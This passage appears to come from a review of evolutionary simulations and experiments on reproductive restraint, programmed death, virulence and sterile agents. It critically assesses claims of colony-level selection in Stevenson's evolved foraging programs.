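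How far offspring can disperse without the population dying out depends on the size of the grid. The grid has to be large enough for some neighbourhoods to fail while others do well. Agents whose offspring could land one cell away in any direction, including diagonally, died out after an average of 5,800 steps on a 50 by 50 grid but persisted on a 100 by 100 grid. When offspring could land up to three cells away, the agents always died out on a 250 by 250 grid, survived in three runs out of ten at 500 by 500, and always survived at 750 by 750.

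These results probably explain why restraint did not evolve in Stevenson's baseline world. The grid was small, agents could travel several cells per turn, and food could regrow in a cell without spreading from a neighbouring one. A greedy family could therefore leave the cells it had depleted, and the food there soon grew back.

### A signal that comes to mean overcrowding

In the second part of their study, Werfel and Bar-Yam added a simple form of communication. A predator surrounded by other predators sends a short-range signal. Every predator of this type also inherits a response that changes its breeding rate while it receives the signal. The response can raise or lower the breeding rate, and mutates in the same way as the ordinary breeding rate.

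The predators consistently evolved to breed less when they received the signal. They also evolved to breed faster when they did not receive it, which helps explain why the signal was useful. A fixed low breeding rate protects the prey in crowded places but misses chances to expand in open ones. With the signal, a lineage can expand quickly where there is room and slow down near its crowded interior. In NECSI's animation, signalling predators compete with predators that can only evolve a fixed breeding rate, and the fixed-rate predators go extinct.

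The surrounded predator gives up nothing, since it has no room to breed. Any sacrifice comes from neighbours that receive the signal and still have a free prey site beside them. A cheat that ignores the signal can take such sites, which is the weakness critics saw in Wynne-Edwards's proposal. But the cheat's offspring also ignore the signal, settle around it and soon run short of prey. When Werfel and Bar-Yam introduced selfish individuals into restrained populations, the newcomers always died out eventually.

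Predators in the model cannot evolve to signal falsely and hold their neighbours back, because the program sends the signal whenever a predator is surrounded. Signalling did evolve among the robots of Floreano and colleagues, and unrelated robots came to mislead one another. False signals might do badly on Werfel and Bar-Yam's grid because they would mostly mislead relatives, but the simulation does not test this. It shows that a response to accurate signals can evolve and withstand competition from agents that ignore them.

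### Feeding restraint and alarm calls in patchy habitats

John Pepper and Barbara Smuts studied the same problem by looking at the layout of the food. In their simulations, published in 2000 and 2002, foragers graze on plants that grow in patches with bare ground between them. A restrained forager leaves part of each plant uneaten, which lets the plant regrow faster, while an unrestrained one eats nearly all of it. In a second set of runs, the heritable trait was alarm calling, which warns nearby foragers about a predator but puts the caller at greater risk.

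Restrained feeding and alarm calling could both spread when food grew in small, well-separated patches, but both were outcompeted when plants covered the landscape evenly. The foragers stayed together because the food was there, although they were not assigned to groups and could not recognise relatives. Greedy foragers ruined the plants in their own patch, while patches of restrained foragers went on producing young. Alarm calls do not protect the plants, so their spread depended more directly on the patches keeping callers and their descendants together.

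Pepper and Smuts's 2002 paper added that restraint can create assortment even among agents without recent common ancestors. If foragers tend to leave poor places and stay in good ones, restrained foragers improve their surroundings and so stay together. The same process can also work against restraint. Under some settings, restrained foragers met each other less often than expected by chance, presumably because greedy foragers that had ruined one patch moved to patches others had spared.

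### Dying with food left over

Early death is a more extreme form of restraint. In *Programed Death is Favored by Natural Selection in Spatial Systems* (Werfel, Ingber and Bar-Yam, 2015), each agent inherits an internal death rate q as well as a breeding rate p. An agent that dies of the internal cause leaves its remaining food behind, where its descendants and other relatives nearby are the most likely to use it, whereas an agent that exhausts its site leaves an empty space. Agents with a q of zero are called "immortal", although they still die when their food runs out.

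Most runs used a 250 by 250 grid with edges that wrapped around. At the start, 5 per cent of sites held agents with random values of p and q, 40 per cent held food alone, and the rest were empty. Each newborn's p had a 12.75 per cent chance of changing by 0.005, up or down, and its q had the same chance. Giving birth usually used no food, so that an agent could not save its own food by breeding slowly. Because q cannot fall below zero, mutation alone might have kept its average above zero. The experimenters therefore reduced the size of mutations step by step before taking final measurements.

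With g and v both at 0.05, the death rate q settled at about 0.185 and the breeding rate p at its maximum of 1. When q was fixed at zero, p evolved to less than 1. Early death therefore largely replaced slow breeding when q could evolve. With q at 0.185, an agent lives for 4.3 steps on average, compared with 20 when q is zero, and 79 per cent of deaths leave food behind.

The evolved death rate followed the food supply. Across all the settings, it was close to

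q = 0.245 × (g/v)^−1.07

Doubling the regrowth of food relative to its consumption therefore roughly halved the death rate. The average internally set lifespan, 1/q, was 2.7 steps when g was 0.13 and v was 0.2, but 170 steps when g was 0.2 and v was 0.005.

Early death also helped whole populations survive. With g at 0.01 and v at 0.05 or more, immortal populations died out even on grids of 2,000 by 2,000, while populations with an evolved death rate persisted on grids of 250 by 250.

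### Which assumptions matter

Werfel and colleagues tried many changes to the rules. The table shows a selection from the 2017 paper, with g and v at 0.05 unless otherwise noted.

| Change to the model | Evolved death rate q |
|---|---|
| None | 0.185 |
| Food on a site runs down gradually | 0.277 |
| Offspring can displace neighbouring agents | 0.40 |
| Offspring can land up to two cells away | 0.16 |
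| Agents can move to free food nearby | 0.032 |
| Each birth has a 40 per cent chance of exhausting the site | 0.052 |
| Food spreads from sites in use, at a third of the normal rate | 0.010 |
| Food spreads from sites in use, at half the normal rate | 0 |
| Food can spread up to five cells | 0 |
| Food can spread up to five cells, with v at 0.1 | 0.11 |
| Two parents, the second from nearby (g = 0.1, v = 0.2) | 0.087 |
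| Two parents, the second from anywhere (g = 0.1, v = 0.2) | 0 |

Werfel and colleagues conclude that self-limited lifespan is the generic result in spatial environments with limited resources. The table supports this across changes to the agents, because early death evolved under several different rules for moving, breeding and eating, and also when agents inherited a fixed lifespan instead of a constant risk of death. But limited resources produce this result only if agents can exhaust the food in their own neighbourhood for long enough to hurt their descendants. Letting food spread five cells instead of one removed the effect, and faster consumption restored it.

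The last two rows show that mixing the rules has the same effect as mixing the agents. In these runs, each offspring's p and q were the averages of its two parents' values. When the second parent could come from anywhere, agents in a depleted area no longer had particularly greedy offspring, and q fell to zero.

Most biologists explain ageing without assuming that death has any direct benefit. Selection is weak against harmful mutations that act late in life, and it can favour genes that help the young but harm the old. Werfel and colleagues quote one objection to programmed death, among others, that a mutant with a broken death program would benefit from other individuals' sacrifice and live longer itself. They tested this by changing one agent in an established population and following its descendants until either they or the residents had died out. In 4.5 million attempts, immortal newcomers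 never took over a population with an evolved death rate. They would have done so roughly 270 times if they had succeeded at the rates that the 2015 preprint of *Theory and associated phenomenology* reports for newcomers that, like the residents, could die from internal causes.

In the other direction, newcomers whose descendants could evolve a death rate took over immortal populations in 1.2 to 2.5 per cent of attempts. They succeeded 44 to 1,300 times as often as immortal newcomers did. The percentages are low because most new lineages die out by chance within a few steps.

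The evidence from real animals is more mixed. When the simulation included deaths from outside causes such as predators, the evolved internal death rate fell and total mortality stayed about the same. This fits a study of guppies in which fish from populations with more predators had longer natural lifespans. But in a laboratory experiment with well-mixed fruit flies, higher mortality from outside causes led to the evolution of shorter lives, as the standard theories predict. That result does not contradict the spatial model, whose prediction does not apply to mixed populations. Neither study shows that any animal's lifespan evolved because death left food for its descendants.

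### A gain that lasts for generations and then reverses

To see how a longer-lived variant loses, Werfel and colleagues switched mutation off, introduced a single mutant into a settled population and counted its descendants. They averaged the counts over 40,000 introductions at a time. Mutants with shorter lives than the residents did worse throughout. Mutants with longer lives did better at first, and some kept their lead for hundreds of generations before falling behind.

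The mutant begins with an advantage because it is born into a neighbourhood that the residents have kept well stocked. In the 2015 paper by Werfel and colleagues, an agent's expected number of offspring over its lifetime is

ρp/(v + q)

where ρ is the number of neighbouring sites with free food, adjusted for rivals that might take them first. With g and v at 0.1, the residents evolved a q of 0.215 and a p of almost 1, so a ρ of about 0.315 gives each of them one offspring. An immortal mutant in the same surroundings can expect about three. But within a few dozen steps its descendants have changed the local food supply to the level typical of their own strain. Between steps 51 and 100, longer-lived mutants could already expect fewer offspring than the residents.

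A lineage can stay ahead in numbers long after its members have become less fit. Suppose a greedy lineage grows by 20 per cent per generation for ten generations and then shrinks by 2 per cent per generation, while a restrained one stays constant. The greedy lineage peaks at 6.2 times its original size and falls below that size only in generation 101. A researcher who counted offspring in the first generation, or compared the sizes of the two lineages after 50 generations, would conclude that the greedy lineage was winning.

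Werfel and colleagues therefore use time-dependent fitness, the average number of descendants at a chosen point in the future. As one example, they cite evidence that women who live longer after their last birth have more grandchildren, although a woman's lifespan is unrelated to how many children she has.

The Price equation covers one generation at a time, so a researcher using it would find selection favouring greed for the greedy lineage's first ten generations and restraint afterwards. If agents in a simulation alter their food supply, researchers need to follow lineages until the food supply has responded, and to run the simulation for many times longer than that.

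### Viruses that evolve restraint

In *Local migration promotes competitive restraint in a host–pathogen 'tragedy of the commons'* (2006), Benjamin Kerr and colleagues tested how mixing affects living populations. They grew the bacterium *Escherichia coli* in many separate wells and infected it with T4, a virus that kills the cells it infects. At regular intervals they moved small samples between wells, only to neighbouring wells in one treatment and to any well in the other.

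Viruses that could reach any well became "rapacious", while those that could reach only neighbouring wells became "prudent". Rapacious viruses displaced prudent ones when the two shared a well, but prudent viruses produced more offspring when they had the bacteria to themselves. Restraint therefore benefited a group of restrained viruses even though it was a disadvantage in direct competition. A follow-up, *Unrestricted migration favours virulent pathogens in experimental metapopulations* (2010), found that restricted migration favoured T4 viruses with low infectivity and low virulence.

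Low infectivity does not always involve a sacrifice. *Fitness benefits of low infectivity in a spatially structured population of bacteriophages* examines viruses that evolved for 550 generations on agar plates. A single change in a coat protein made them attach to bacteria more slowly. They produced larger clear spots in the bacterial layer, with more viruses per unit of area. A simulation suggested that less sticky viruses drift further before they infect a cell, and so reach more bacteria. Such a virus may itself benefit from attaching slowly, so a researcher who measured only infectivity could mistake a better way of spreading for restraint.

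### When helpful neighbours are also rivals

Limited dispersal keeps relatives nearby, where they compete for places, and this competition can cancel the benefit of helping them. Suppose an agent gives up one offspring so that a related neighbour can have three more, in a patch with a fixed number of places. If the three extra offspring stay, they take places from other local offspring, who are just as likely to carry the helper's rule. The rule then gains nothing from the extra offspring, and the helper still has one fewer of its own. The mathematician Peter Taylor proved in 1992 that the benefit cancels exactly in a simple model of this kind, however far offspring disperse.

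One reply is that the number of places need not be fixed. Restraint lets a neighbourhood produce more food and support more agents, and the extra agents can move into land that greedy lineages have emptied. In one invasion on Werfel's grid, the area held by agents with evolved lifespans grew like that of a circle whose radius increases at a constant speed. The lineage expanded at its border, where its offspring mostly displaced unrelated agents.

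A second reply is that competition between relatives can favour restraint, because an agent that breeds less leaves its neighbours with fewer rivals, whereas helping a neighbour to breed adds more. *Adaptation and the evolution of parasite virulence in a connected world* (Wild, Gardner and West, 2009) developed this argument for parasites. Its model has infinitely many patches with up to five hosts in each. Faster-growing parasites infect new hosts at a higher rate but also kill their own host sooner. Virulence, z, is the extra death rate of an infected host, and the transmission rate in the main example is 5z/(1 + z). A proportion of transmission goes to randomly chosen other patches, and the rest stays local.

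If all transmission goes to other patches, selection maximises the number of new infections that each infected host causes. An uninfected host in the example dies at rate 1, so this number is proportional to

5z/(1 + z)²

which is highest when z is 1. As more transmission stays local, z evolves to lower values, although in the examples that Wild and colleagues plot it remains above about 0.7. The review *The adaptive evolution of virulence* reports a broad consensus among theorists that restricted movement favours lower virulence.

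Faster local transmission uses up the patch's uninfected hosts. Let C be the resulting loss for a single parasite, l the number of infected hosts in the patch, and r the relatedness between their parasites. From the point of view of spreading its rules, a slightly more virulent parasite then pays a competition cost of

C × [1 + r(l − 1)]

The 1 in the brackets is the parasite's own loss, which Wild and colleagues call self-shading, and r(l − 1) is the loss to its relatives, or kin shading. With four infected hosts and r at one third, the two are equal. Self-shading would remain even if r were zero, so some of the restraint in a structured population can benefit the individual that shows it, without kin selection.

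Local transmission also creates an opposing pressure, towards higher virulence. A parasite that kills its host dies too, but it leaves space for a new, uninfected host, which often benefits the parasite's relatives. In the numerical results, this effect was never strong enough to raise virulence above its level in a mixed population. If hosts seldom disperse, the effect can reverse, because the patch then depends on its own hosts to produce new ones.

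### Kin selection or selection between groups?

Wild and colleagues were responding to claims by David Sloan Wilson and others that the virus experiments supported Wynne-Edwards. They concluded that low virulence is an adaptation of the individual parasite that maximises the parasite's inclusive fitness.

Wade, Wilson and colleagues (2010), in *Multilevel and kin selection in a connected world*, disagreed with this conclusion. Their 18 authors also included Werfel and Bar-Yam. They used the Price equation to split the parasite model into selection within patches, which favours higher virulence, and selection among patches, which favours lower virulence. If X is the effect of slightly higher virulence on the prospects of each parasite in the patch, through the hosts and rivals that remain, the among-patch part is

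X × r × l

The within-patch part contains everything else, and the two parts add up to exactly the equation Wild and colleagues started from. If r is zero, the among-patch part vanishes. As with Hamilton's rule and the Price equation earlier, the two sides divide the same total in different ways. *Social Bacteriophages*, a review of cooperation among viruses that infect bacteria, uses both descriptions within a single paragraph.

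In a reply published alongside the criticism, Wild, Gardner and West pointed out that their critics disputed none of their results and made no new predictions. They accused the critics of confusing selection with adaptation. Selection may act on a parasite at several levels, but Wild and colleagues argued that a patch of parasites can be adapted as a unit only if selection within the patch is negligible, which is Gardner and Grafen's standard. Selection within patches is strong in this model, as the critics had shown.

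The reply is correct under that standard, because virulence settles where the two pressures balance, which need not be where a patch of parasites would do best. These models therefore do not show colony-level optimisation in the strict sense. But anyone trying to understand a simulation who describes restraint only as an individual adaptation will miss that restrained agents tend to lose to greedier agents beside them, as Kerr's prudent viruses did whenever they shared a well with rapacious ones.

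Wade and colleagues also argue that both inclusive fitness and group selection miss differences between regions that take many generations to appear, because both theories describe a steady state within one generation. Goodnight, Rauch and colleagues had gone further in *Evolution in spatial predator-prey models and the "prudent predator"* (2008), concluding that neither kin selection nor group selection can describe how greedy variants fail.

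That conclusion seems too strong. Wild and colleagues weight each parasite by its reproductive value, its long-term genetic contribution, so their calculation does include later generations. But their model has no distances between patches. A parasite that leaves its patch is equally likely to reach any other, so a lineage cannot gradually ruin a whole region as it can on Werfel's grid. This limitation of the patch model does not show that a more detailed calculation of inclusive fitness would fail.

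A grid has no ready-made colonies, which makes both methods harder to apply. Werfel and colleagues measured the average size of clusters of touching agents. With g at 0.05 and v at 0.1, it was 8.2 for immortal agents and 1.08 for agents with an evolved lifespan, so most of the agents that evolved to die early touched no other agent. If each cluster counts as a colony, almost all selection is between colonies, because nearly every colony has one member. A more sensible definition of a colony would include all the agents that draw on the same stretch of food, but the colony's size would then depend on how far and for how long depletion spreads. Relatedness raises the same problem, since its value depends on which agents count as neighbours.

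Researchers can identify the cause of restraint by changing the simulation, without deciding where a colony ends. Nahum, Harding and Kerr did this in *Evolution of Restraint in a Structured Rock–Paper–Scissors Community* (2011) for three strains of *E. coli*: one that produces a toxin, one that is sensitive to it and one that is resistant. The producer kills the sensitive strain, the sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one, and the resistant strain outgrows the producer. Resistant cells that grow faster push out nearby producers, which allows sensitive cells to move in and displace the resistant ones. Faster growth therefore harms the resistant lineage by removing the producers that protected it, rather than by depleting its food.

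In the laboratory, the resistant strain evolved the lowest competitive ability when all three strains were present and migration was restricted to neighbouring wells. It became more competitive when migration was unrestricted or when it lived alone. Nahum and colleagues then ran a simulation with two controls. The first shuffled the wells that contained only resistant cells at the start of every cycle, so that fast growers no longer stayed near the damage they caused, and the cells evolved faster growth. The second confined a resistant population to the same patches as in the full simulation, but its mutations did not affect whether a patch survived. After 100 cycles, the division into patches accounted for part of the slower growth because it delayed the spread of faster mutants. After 400 cycles, these cells grew as fast as the shuffled ones. Lasting restraint evolved only when fast growth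 made a lineage's own patch more likely to disappear.

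## Evolved foraging programs and the appearance of sterile agents

On Werfel's grid, evolution could adjust how fast agents bred and how long they lived, but the experimenters wrote the rest of the agents' behaviour. In the main part of his 2022 paper, Stevenson let the whole foraging routine evolve. In some of these runs, most agents ended up with no instruction to reproduce, and he took this as evidence that selection was acting on the colony. Sterility can suggest colony-level selection because a sterile agent leaves no copies of its own rules, but copying errors and long lives can also fill a colony with sterile agents without benefiting the colony.

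### Fast breeders under fixed foraging rules

In Stevenson's baseline world, where all agents forage in the same way, selection favoured the fastest breeders and the colony kept crashing. *Agentization of Two Population-Driven Models of Mathematical Biology* (Stevenson, 2021) shows how these crashes happen. Agents spread across the grid in waves that eat everything in their path. They can see and move only six cells, so the last agents of a wave may starve on bare ground while food is plentiful elsewhere. The colony survives only if a few agents remain behind the wave, where food is growing back. In one run, a few stragglers at cycle 144 had started a new generation by cycle 149. The next wave left no agents behind, and by cycle 161 the last agents were about to starve. The logistic equation does not capture this kind of extinction because it assumes that all agents draw on the same well-mixed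 food supply.

Fast breeders quickly displaced slow ones in *Competitive Exclusion in an Artificial Foraging Ecosystem* (Stevenson, 2022). Stevenson started with 100 slow breeders, whose attempts to breed succeeded one time in 80, and added ten agents that succeeded one time in ten. The slow breeders died out in all ten runs, after an average of 654 cycles. When the added agents succeeded one time in 15, the slow breeders lasted 1,223 cycles on average.

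### Programs built from six instructions

In the version with evolving behaviour, each agent carries a program of up to 27 instructions of six kinds. Four kinds make the agent look up, down, left or right and store the position of the richest cell found so far. "Move" takes the agent to the stored position, or to a random one if nothing is stored, where it harvests the food and burns three units. "Reproduce" places one offspring in an empty neighbouring cell, if the agent has enough food and the attempt succeeds. The agent runs its program in order, resumes each cycle where it stopped, and returns to the start when it reaches the end.

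Stevenson varied the number of instructions an agent could execute per cycle from one to six. Six are enough for the baseline routine of four looks, a move and an attempt to breed, and populations that started with this program behaved just like the baseline. With fewer, an agent must trade off looking, moving and breeding. An agent that does not move during a cycle harvests the cell it is standing on and still burns three units.

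The grid and its carrying capacity of about 833 agents are the same as in the baseline. Each run began with 400 programs of random length and content, and usually lasted 10,000 or 50,000 cycles. Each offspring inherited a copy of its parent's program. At a fixed rate per birth, the copy contained one error in a random place, which changed, added or deleted an instruction. All agents had the same chance of succeeding when they tried to breed and used the same amount of food per birth, and neither value evolved.

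### Breeding less to eat more

In one run with three instructions per cycle, the early programs bred so fast that population size fluctuated widely. After about 1,500 cycles, a copying error changed one reproduce instruction into a move. Agents with the new program displaced those with the parent program, and the fluctuations shrank. Unlike in the baseline, slower breeding had spread within a single colony.

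Stevenson argues that such changes benefit both the individual and the colony, and counts them as evidence of colony-level optimisation. But the mutant and its parent shared one grid, and a calmer population helps every program on it. The calm therefore cannot explain why the mutant displaced its parent, unless the mutant's descendants lived in calmer neighbourhoods of their own, as slow breeders did on Werfel's grid. More likely, the mutant spread because it gathered food at a point in its program where its parent tried to breed.

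This trade-off is clearest with one instruction per cycle, when each attempt to breed takes up a whole cycle. The agent stays on a cell it has just emptied, gains the one unit that has regrown and burns three, for a net loss of two. Moving to a full cell brings in four units and burns three, for a net gain of one. In one of Stevenson's settings, a birth used five units and one attempt in ten succeeded, which adds half a unit to the average loss per attempt. To make up the total loss of 2.5 units, a program with one reproduce instruction and five moves must gain at least 0.5 units per move on average, while one with 25 moves needs only 0.1.

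The programs that took over in these runs had one reproduce instruction followed by a string of moves, and programs with more moves displaced those with fewer. The fittest program at the end of the run with this setting had 26 instructions. The population grew as the programs got longer. As in the well-mixed version of Werfel's model, the winners were probably the agents that could survive on the least food. They tried to breed less often than their rivals, but this was not a sacrifice if trying more often would have left them hungry.

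When births required no resources and every attempt succeeded, programs instead evolved to breed at the first opportunity. When agents executed one instruction per cycle, 92 per cent of them died each cycle and newborns replaced them. The population was stable and well above 833, because that figure assumes that each agent finds the three units it needs, and most of these agents found less and starved. Four of 40 random starts produced a program consisting of a single reproduce instruction. Agents running it never moved and lived for at most two cycles, breeding in each.

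Stevenson infers a colony's fitness from the size and steadiness of its population, and by this measure the colonies of short-lived breeders did well. But no colony in these runs reproduced, so large, steady colonies did not leave more daughter colonies than others. Individual-level optimisation can explain why attempts to breed became rare when they carried a high penalty and constant when they carried none.

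### Search patterns that coexist

In another run, two programs together displaced a fast-breeding one after about 2,000 cycles. Agents running one of the two programs swept east-north-east across the grid, and agents running the other swept roughly south. The population stayed about the same size but fluctuated less. Around cycle 8,200, a change to one instruction in the southward program produced agents that headed south-south-west. These displaced the east-north-east sweepers and then coexisted with their parent program.

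Stevenson thinks these paired patterns suggest cooperative foraging. They could also persist because agents that search in different directions compete less. If most agents sweep south, an agent that takes another route may find cells the others have missed. Each pattern then does best when rare, which is enough to keep both in the colony. A researcher could distinguish the two explanations by removing all agents with one program. If the programs help each other, the remaining agents should do worse per head at the same population density, but if the programs only compete along different routes, the remaining agents should do no worse.

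### Colonies with a sterile majority

Stevenson presents two runs in which sterile agents came to make up more than half of the population. In both, agents executed two instructions per cycle, one birth in a hundred included a copying error, and an attempt to breed always succeeded if the agent had enough food and space. A birth used one unit of food in one run and five in the other.

He concludes that selection favoured sterile agents and that this "demonstrates system level optimization", or CAS1 in Wilson's terms, because these agents never reproduce. He argues that sterile agents use up food and space without breeding, which slows the colony's growth and helps it avoid crashes.

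The benefit he proposes is plausible. In the earlier logistic equation example, the population swung widely when the growth rate r was 2.5. If half of the agents never breed, the colony's r is only 1.25. A population of 600 then goes to 810, 838 and 832, and settles near the carrying capacity. But a benefit to the colony does not establish why sterility became common, just as beaver dams benefit a valley's wildlife without having evolved for that purpose.

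Each of Stevenson's runs contained only one colony, so the between-colony term of the Price equation is zero. One could divide the grid into neighbourhoods and look for selection between them, but Stevenson did not, and he left competition between colonies to future work.

### Inherited programs are genotypes

Stevenson describes the fixed settings for breeding success and birth cost as the colony's genome, and the programs as phenotypes, the forms that a genome produces. On this view, every colony is a clone whose members behave differently. Biologists call it phenotypic plasticity when the same genes produce different forms in different surroundings. For example, a female honey bee larva becomes a queen or a worker depending on how the colony feeds it.

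Stevenson's agents inherit their programs from their parents, with copying errors, and pass them on to their offspring, so the programs act as genotypes. Within these colonies, one inherited program repeatedly displaced another. This could not happen in a colony of true clones, because there would be no inherited differences for selection to act on.

The sterile agents also differ from worker bees in how they became sterile. A bee's rules for developing into a worker are passed on because the queen carries them too, as in the model by Twyman and Gardner. A sterile agent lacks the instruction that made its parent fertile. Stevenson's six instructions include no way to switch reproduction off under particular conditions, so a fertile agent cannot carry an unused rule for becoming sterile.

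Fertile relatives could still share a tendency to produce sterile offspring. A program with one reproduce instruction becomes sterile if an error disables that instruction, while a program with two needs two such errors. Stevenson suggests that fertile programs may contain sequences that make sterile offspring more likely. Selection could favour such programs, but he did not test whether it did.

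### How sterile agents can accumulate

Sterile agents may become common simply because copying errors keep producing them and they live for a long time. Two facts reported in *The Struggle for Existence* (Stevenson, 2023) support this explanation: agents in its simulated world die only of starvation, and programs that had lost their reproduce instruction were slightly fitter than fertile ones. Since sterile programs leave no copies, "fitter" must mean that their agents were better at surviving or competing for food.

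A simple calculation, which does not appear in Stevenson's papers, shows how much longer sterile agents would have to live. Suppose that F fertile and S sterile agents die at rates d_F and d_S per cycle, that B agents are born per cycle, and that a fraction u of newborns are sterile. If both populations are steady, births of each kind equal deaths, so (1 − u)B = d_F F and uB = d_S S. Dividing the second equation by the first gives

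S/F = [u/(1 − u)] × (d_F/d_S)

which is close to u × d_F/d_S when u is small.

We can work out u from the mutation rules. In a program of L instructions with one reproduce instruction, an error hits that instruction with probability 1/L. Two of the three kinds of error, changing it and deleting it, make the offspring sterile, while adding an instruction does not. At an error rate of 0.01 per birth,

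u = 0.01 × (1/L) × (2/3)

For a two-instruction program, this is about 0.0033, so sterile agents can form a majority only if their death rate is about 300 times lower than that of fertile agents. For a 26-instruction program, it would have to be about 3,900 times lower.

Such a large difference is possible in a world without ageing. To keep its numbers steady, the fertile population must gather enough food for both births and upkeep. A sterile agent that forages equally well spends no food on births, so its store tends to grow. An agent with 30 units stored can survive ten cycles without finding any food, while one that has just spent its reserves on a birth may starve in the next cycle. If a sterile agent's store starts at 20 units, and rises by one unit with probability 0.6 and falls by one unit otherwise, the chance that it ever runs out is about 0.03 per cent.

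Losing the reproduce instruction can even improve foraging. Agents with the program "reproduce, move" move at random because they never look. If an error changes the first instruction, the replacement is a look instruction four times out of five, and the sterile offspring can then find richer cells than its parent could.

Newborns of both kinds start with no food, and many may starve immediately. This should affect both kinds about equally, so the difference in death rates must arise among the survivors. If 400 fertile agents survive for 20 cycles each on average, about 20 die each cycle and 20 others replace them. An extra sterile agent then appears roughly every 15 cycles. If none of the sterile agents die, they outnumber the fertile ones after about 6,000 cycles, well within the length of Stevenson's runs. The sterile agents' share rises throughout, as it did in the runs he presents.

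The death rates in the calculation are constant, but food becomes scarcer as sterile agents accumulate. Fertile agents would probably suffer first because they have smaller reserves, so the sterile share might rise even further. In the Price equation, this kind of increase comes from copying errors. While the fertile population is steady and no sterile agent dies, selection within the colony acts slightly *against* sterility, because fertile agents leave enough fertile descendants to replace themselves, plus a few sterile ones.

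The calculation shows that a sterile majority is not in itself evidence of colony-level selection. It does not prove that sterile agents spread in this way, because Stevenson did not publish separate death rates for the two kinds of agent.

### Selection for fewer defective offspring

Another experiment in the 2023 paper suggests that selection on lineages can work against producing sterile offspring. Reproduction consumed no resources, agents executed two instructions per cycle, and one birth in 30 included an error. The program "reproduce, move" dominated at first. After 20,000 cycles, longer programs that began with the same two instructions displaced it, although their agents died before reaching any of the extra instructions.

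The extra instructions protected the first two from copying errors. Every error in a two-instruction program affects an instruction that the agent uses, but in a 20-instruction program only about one error in ten does. Stevenson confirmed this by giving each instruction its own chance of error, which removed this protection and left longer programs with no advantage.

Selection in this experiment therefore favoured parents with fewer defective offspring. Some defects caused sterility, but others left offspring unable to move, so the result does not isolate selection against sterile offspring. The agents also starved too soon for sterile ones to accumulate. Repeating the test in the runs where most agents were sterile would be more informative. If selection between colonies favours sterility, programs that easily lose their reproduce instruction should spread. If selection acts only on individual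 lineages, programs that protect this instruction should spread instead, as long as the protection does not interfere with foraging.

### Runs that could settle the question

Blocking any copying error that removes an agent's last reproduce instruction would be a simple test of the proposed benefit. If sterile agents protect the colony, populations without them should fluctuate more and die out more often. This test would not show why sterile agents became common, but changing the error rate would help explain it. If they accumulate through mutation alone, halving the error rate should roughly halve the ratio of sterile to fertile agents, as long as death rates do not change.

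Ageing would provide a stronger test. Suppose fertile agents starve at a rate of 5 per cent per cycle, sterile agents never starve, and both also die of old age at the same constant rate. With u at 0.0033, the formula gives the following sterile shares.

| Deaths from old age per cycle | Expected sterile share |
|---|---|
| None | Keeps rising |
| 0.1 per cent | About 15 per cent |
| 1 per cent | About 2 per cent |

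If sterile agents remained the majority while 1 per cent of agents died of old age each cycle, that would be hard to explain by mutation and survival.

Deaths from old age would also make low fertility more dangerous. In such a foraging world with natural deaths, lower fertility keeps the population below its carrying capacity. The survivors are richer, but chance fluctuations are more likely to wipe out the smaller population, and very low fertility ends in extinction. Sterile agents that stabilise a colony of potentially immortal foragers could therefore destroy one whose members age.

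The most direct test of colony-level selection would use many separate grids, with surviving colonies sending founders to empty ones. The founders would have to be fertile, but they could carry programs that often produce sterile offspring. If colonies with such programs lasted longer and founded more colonies, the programs should spread even if they were at a disadvantage within each colony. As a control, the experimenter could regularly shuffle agents among the grids, so that a program no longer benefited from its effects on its own colony.

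Stevenson's seasonal world would be a good setting for a similar test of slow breeding. In one version, a cell's maximum food falls from four units to two in winter. Agents burn three, so they have to live partly on what they stored in summer. Stevenson found that fast breeders, with one success in ten attempts, died out in all 110 runs when they lived alone, after an average of 35,000 cycles, while slow breeders, with one success in 80, survived for more than a million cycles.

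Fast breeders did not always take over mixed colonies in this world. Under the conditions that most favoured coexistence, fast and slow breeders lived together for an average of 310,000 cycles before one type disappeared, though the time varied enormously between runs. Slow breeders sometimes kept the fast ones alive by taking up space in the moving waves of agents, which limited the fast breeders' growth. Colonies of fast breeders died out much sooner than colonies of slow breeders, and selection within mixed colonies was often slow. Slow breeding might therefore spread through selection between colonies if surviving colonies could resettle empty grids.

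### Two clans on one grid

Stevenson (2023), in *Local Sharing and Sociality Effects on Wealth Inequality*, put two competing clans on one grid to study food sharing. An agent about to starve asks its four neighbours for help, and the richest neighbour willing to share gives it just enough to survive the cycle. Agents inherit a rule to share with nobody, with everybody or only with their own clan. They also inherit preferences for seeking or avoiding members of each clan when they choose between equally good cells.

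Both sharing rules disappeared in the runs where sharing and social preferences could evolve, whether there was one clan or two. When one of two clans gained a small lead by chance, its members tended to surround the other clan and eliminate it. Stevenson found no evidence of clan-level optimisation, and suggested that the clans may have had too little time or initial separation for it to emerge.

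These runs were also a poor test because sharing did not benefit the clan. When Stevenson made everyone in a single group share, the group's total food reserves and the average age of its members both fell by half. Even strong selection between clans would therefore be unlikely to favour sharing.

Established sharing clans could still resist selfish invaders under some social preferences. When the residents sought out the invaders, they crowded around them and used up the nearby food and space, and the invaders, who were fewer, died out. With some other combinations of preferences, the two clans coexisted stably. When agents treated members of both clans alike, the selfish clan won. The sharing clans survived because of where their members moved, so their survival is not evidence that sharing helped them.

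### Cells that give up founding new organisms

In a different kind of simulation, many groups competed, and non-reproducing members did evolve to work for their group. *The Evolutionary Origin of Somatic Cells under the Dirty Work Hypothesis* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014) describes a simulation of 400 digital organisms, each a colony of up to 25 cells. Every cell is a self-copying program that can also perform logical operations to earn resources for the organism. Once an organism has gathered 500 units of resources, the simulation randomly picks one of its eligible cells to found a new organism, which replaces another chosen at random.

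A cell can execute an instruction that makes it and its descendants ineligible to found new organisms. These cells can still divide inside their own organism, so they are not sterile agents in the sense used for Stevenson's colonies. They resemble the non-reproductive cells of an animal's body, such as skin cells.

Every operation except the simplest could damage the program of the cell that performed it. Goldsby and colleagues varied the probability that each instruction in the cell's program would mutate when the cell performed such an operation, and evolved 30 populations at each setting.

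| Condition | Ineligible cells |
|---|---|
| Operations cause no damage | Rare |
| Chance of damage 0.00075 per instruction | 72 per cent of cells, doing 99 per cent of the damaging work |
| Same chance, but damage spread evenly among eligible cells | 6 per cent of cells |
| Chance of damage 0.0075 or higher | Less common again |

At the 0.00075 setting, an ineligible cell performed about 64 damaging operations on average, enough to alter about 5 per cent of its instructions. An eligible cell performed only 0.59, so the cells that could found new organisms kept nearly intact programs. At the highest settings, the operations were so damaging that selection eliminated them, and ineligible cells had no dangerous work to take over.

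Mutation could produce the blocking instruction in every condition, but ineligible cells stayed rare in the condition without damage. Their abundance at intermediate damage is therefore good evidence that selection favoured a division of labour. Stevenson's runs do not provide such evidence.

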